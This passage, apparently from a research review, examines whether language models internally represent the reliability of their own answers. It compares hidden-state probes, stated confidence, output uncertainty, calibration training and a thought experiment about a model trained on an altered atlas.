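| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.012 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
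| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | 0.015 | −0.007 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | 0.022 | −0.006 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

When the models disagreed, every model's own states had a small advantage on both factual datasets, but not on MATH, a set of maths problems. On the factual datasets, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15. This would fit a signal that arises when the model retrieves a fact, since models have learned different facts, while the difficulty of a maths problem may depend more on the problem itself.

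The factual advantage of about 5% that Ashuach and colleagues report is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. Their figures imply that on TriviaQA disagreements, the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer.

The disagreement test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. In the example with models A and B, the probe that detects B's successes perfectly is wrong about A on all 20 disagreements. Part of the gap may therefore come from misleading information about B instead of useful information about A. That information would still be specific to B, so the result is some evidence of a small amount of model-specific information in factual tasks. The earlier P(IK) experiment with two 12-billion-parameter models also supported this conclusion.

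Larger models did not show a clearer advantage in predicting their own success in one 2025 study. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict success on MMLU from the question alone. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Accuracy is a weak measure here, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would work about as well. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter.

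Their other results show how well a predictor can work without the target model's hidden states. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight models' answers to questions, each marked correct or incorrect. It predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 when trained only on Llama's answers. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.811 when trained only on Gemma's answers. Records of which answers were correct, including other models' answers, were therefore useful for prediction.

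Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with Ouro, a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times, and finds that the hidden states still carry a signal about which answer is correct. Across different questions, the advantage of hidden states over text is less clear. For 412 responses that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens, a probe of the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier based on the words so far. Only 45 of the responses were wrong, so these figures are rather imprecise. A fine-tuned language model did better than the simple classifier using the same words, and the paper concludes that hidden states do not beat every text-based predictor.

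### "I don't know" answers and the probe

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that questions some models answered with "I don't know" had lower probe scores than questions the models tried to answer and got wrong. The models gave this reply even though the prompts asked for answers in a fixed format. Mistral 7B, for example, gave it when asked for the birth year of Victoria, a member of the German royal family. The researchers suggest that the probe's direction also captures confidence, and that a model abstains only when its confidence is very low.

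The probe's training may also explain why abstentions scored lower than other wrong answers, although the researchers labelled both as wrong. The probe uses the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers, and abstentions can pull the wrong-answer average towards themselves. Suppose some number in the hidden state averages 0 for both right answers and attempted wrong answers, and −10 for abstentions. If a fifth of the answers labelled wrong are abstentions, that group's average is −2. The probe will then give this number some weight, although it has nothing to do with errors among attempted answers. Training the probe on attempted answers alone and then scoring the abstentions would show how much of the link between abstaining and low scores remains.

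Even if a link survived this test, it would only be a correlation. The hidden state before a model outputs "I don't know" has to lead to those words, so a probe could detect the coming abstention without detecting an estimate of reliability. The steering experiments by Ferrando and colleagues are stronger evidence that models use an internal signal when they refuse, but that signal concerns familiarity with a name.

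Cohen and colleagues also found that their probes' predictions correlate with abstention in words. They claim that both instruction tuning and training a model to use a special "I don't know" token strengthen the correctness signal. Their accuracy figures only partly support this. With instruction tuning, the probes' average accuracy over the 16 datasets rose from 0.69 to 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B but stayed at 0.72 for Qwen3 14B. With the special token, it fell from 0.69 to 0.67 for Mistral 7B.

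### The gap between probe readings and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is usually less informative than a probe, which suggests that the model can't freely use the information the probe reads. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

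Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model contains information about its own reliability but fails to "read it out". They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and sampled 50 answers to each question to measure how often the model was correct. One linear probe predicted this success rate from the hidden state when the model was asked only to answer. Another predicted stated confidence from the hidden state when the model was asked only for its confidence. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.55 for success rate and 0.85 for stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer, so the weight vectors were nearly at right angles.

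Miao and Ungar take this as evidence that the model represents the two quantities separately, but probes at right angles can give the same scores. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0 and identical scores. Comparing the two probes' scores on the same questions would be a better test. The result also depends on the method and the prompt. Using differences of averages instead of fitted weights, Miao and Ungar found cosine similarities as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response.

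Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects the model's stated confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, average stated confidence was 48% without steering, 18% with the strongest downward steering and 88% with the strongest upward steering. Miao and Ungar then built a system that estimates accuracy with the first probe and steers the stated confidence to match. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

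The improvement shows that the probe's estimate is useful and that outside control can change the model's stated confidence. It doesn't show that the model can connect the estimate to its stated confidence by itself, because the researchers' software makes that connection. Printing the probe's estimate next to the answer would give users the same information.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a similar gap in an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts world events. Probes on its hidden states were much better calibrated than the probabilities it stated, and the same was true of two other models. Better calibration alone is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the probes were trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. Adjusting the stated probabilities to fit those outcomes would probably have reduced their calibration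 error too.

In a second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the forecasting model's input and measured how its forecast, its written reasoning and the probe's readings changed. The size of the change in the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probe's readings, but only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning. The hidden states therefore reflected influences missing from the written reasoning. This result concerns the reasons for a forecast more than its reliability, but it makes it more plausible that a model's statements can omit useful information.

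### Training a model to state its reliability

Rewarding accurate confidence can narrow the gap. Sarfati and colleagues describe a method by Damani and colleagues in which the model states a probability with each answer and receives an added reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the mark. Like the cross-entropy loss, the Brier score is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the answer's chance of being right. A confident error therefore reduces the reward more than a wrong guess given with low confidence.

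Such training does not always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that matched how much its own sampled answers agreed, but the test specified in advance gave a negative result. A modified method later worked, but that result needs replication because the change was made after the original test failed.

When this kind of training succeeds, the model can use information about its reliability in what it says, so the third premise holds for the trained model, though it may not have held before training. The model learns from marks which of its answers are wrong, just as a probe learns from labels, so the training may create this ability rather than reveal it.

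Training a model to refuse questions also seems to work poorly where probes work poorly. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its right answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

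### The same argument for output uncertainty

Output uncertainty also predicts errors, and it belongs to the model by definition, because researchers calculate it from the model's output distribution. It governs behaviour too: DeepSeek-V3 could give three different dates for the same birthday because its distribution was spread over different answers. In this sense, output uncertainty meets the third premise more easily than a probe's signal does.

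A model's answers can follow a probability distribution without the model representing that distribution. A loaded die may land on six half the time, but no part of the die records that probability. Similarly, a language model could spread its probability over many dates without representing that it is unsure of the date. Semantic entropy is a property of many possible answers, but a single run produces only one, so the model would need an internal estimate of semantic entropy to use it within that run.

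There is fairly good evidence that such estimates exist. Semantic entropy probes can often predict the spread of a model's answers before it writes any of them. In the forecasting study, Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter model answer before reasoning, and a single run largely recovered the answer and confidence it would give after reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues found that output probability predicted when models would abstain. These results support the claim that models use something related to their output uncertainty, but they don't show that it is a judgement about the model itself.

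Models' stated confidence reflects this uncertainty poorly. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with output probabilities on eight classification tasks and with semantic entropy on two text-generation tasks, using 30 models. On the classification tasks, stated confidence and output probabilities for individual questions were weakly related on average, but the relationship was stronger for easier questions and more capable base models. Instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence and were worse calibrated. Stated confidence can therefore diverge from output uncertainty as well as from the internal signals that probes detect.

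A separate model can be a better guide to a model's reliability than the model's own output uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter predictor on the records of eight models, including Llama 3 70B, and its AUROC on MMLU was 0.265 higher than that of Llama 3 70B's confidence in its own answers. But output probability does seem to contain some model-specific information. Seo and colleagues had models answer in one word, and confidence scores from these answers worked particularly well on datasets where the questions alone revealed little about whether the model would answer correctly.

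### A model taught a falsehood

Suppose a developer trains a model on text in which Sydney is always the capital of Australia, and changes every related fact to match. The model answers "Sydney" every time, so its semantic entropy is zero. A probe trained on other subjects would probably give the answer a high score, since the hidden state should resemble the one for any well-known fact.

Suppose the developer has changed the capital of every country in the southern hemisphere. A researcher trains a probe on half of these countries and an equal number of northern ones, marking the model's answers against a real atlas. The probe can learn that answers about southern capitals are wrong, and so flag "Sydney". If the researcher instead marked the answers against an atlas with the developer's changes, a probe trained on the same hidden states would accept "Sydney". When the first probe flags "Sydney",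 does the model know that its answer is wrong?

The argument against saying that the model knows its answer is wrong is that nothing in the model favours the real atlas over the altered one. The hidden state shows that the question is about a southern country, but the information that such answers are wrong comes from the researcher's marks. The model has never had those marks, so it cannot act on that information. Similarly, a person who grew up with only the altered atlas would not know that the capital was wrong, even if someone else could predict the mistake from where that person went to school.

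The case for saying that the model knew about its mistake is stronger if the developer missed some facts. The model might have learned that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra and that parliaments usually meet in the capital. It could still fail to use this evidence when asked for the capital, much as people can overlook a contradiction between two of their beliefs. If the model corrected itself when asked where the parliament meets, it would be reasonable to say that it had known enough to recognise the mistake.

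To distinguish these cases, researchers could train a probe only on subjects the developer had not altered, then apply it to the altered facts. If the probe flagged those facts as false, and changing the corresponding part of the hidden state made the model revise its answer or abstain, the model would have usable information about its own error. If the probe flagged the falsehoods only after training on labeled examples of them, the knowledge that they were false could have come from the labels rather than the model.

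The associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied are the nearest natural equivalent, since they come from strong associations in the training text. Even probes trained on labeled examples of these errors reached AUROCs of only 0.69 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. It is more plausible that these models usually contain little information indicating that an answer like "Chicago" is wrong.
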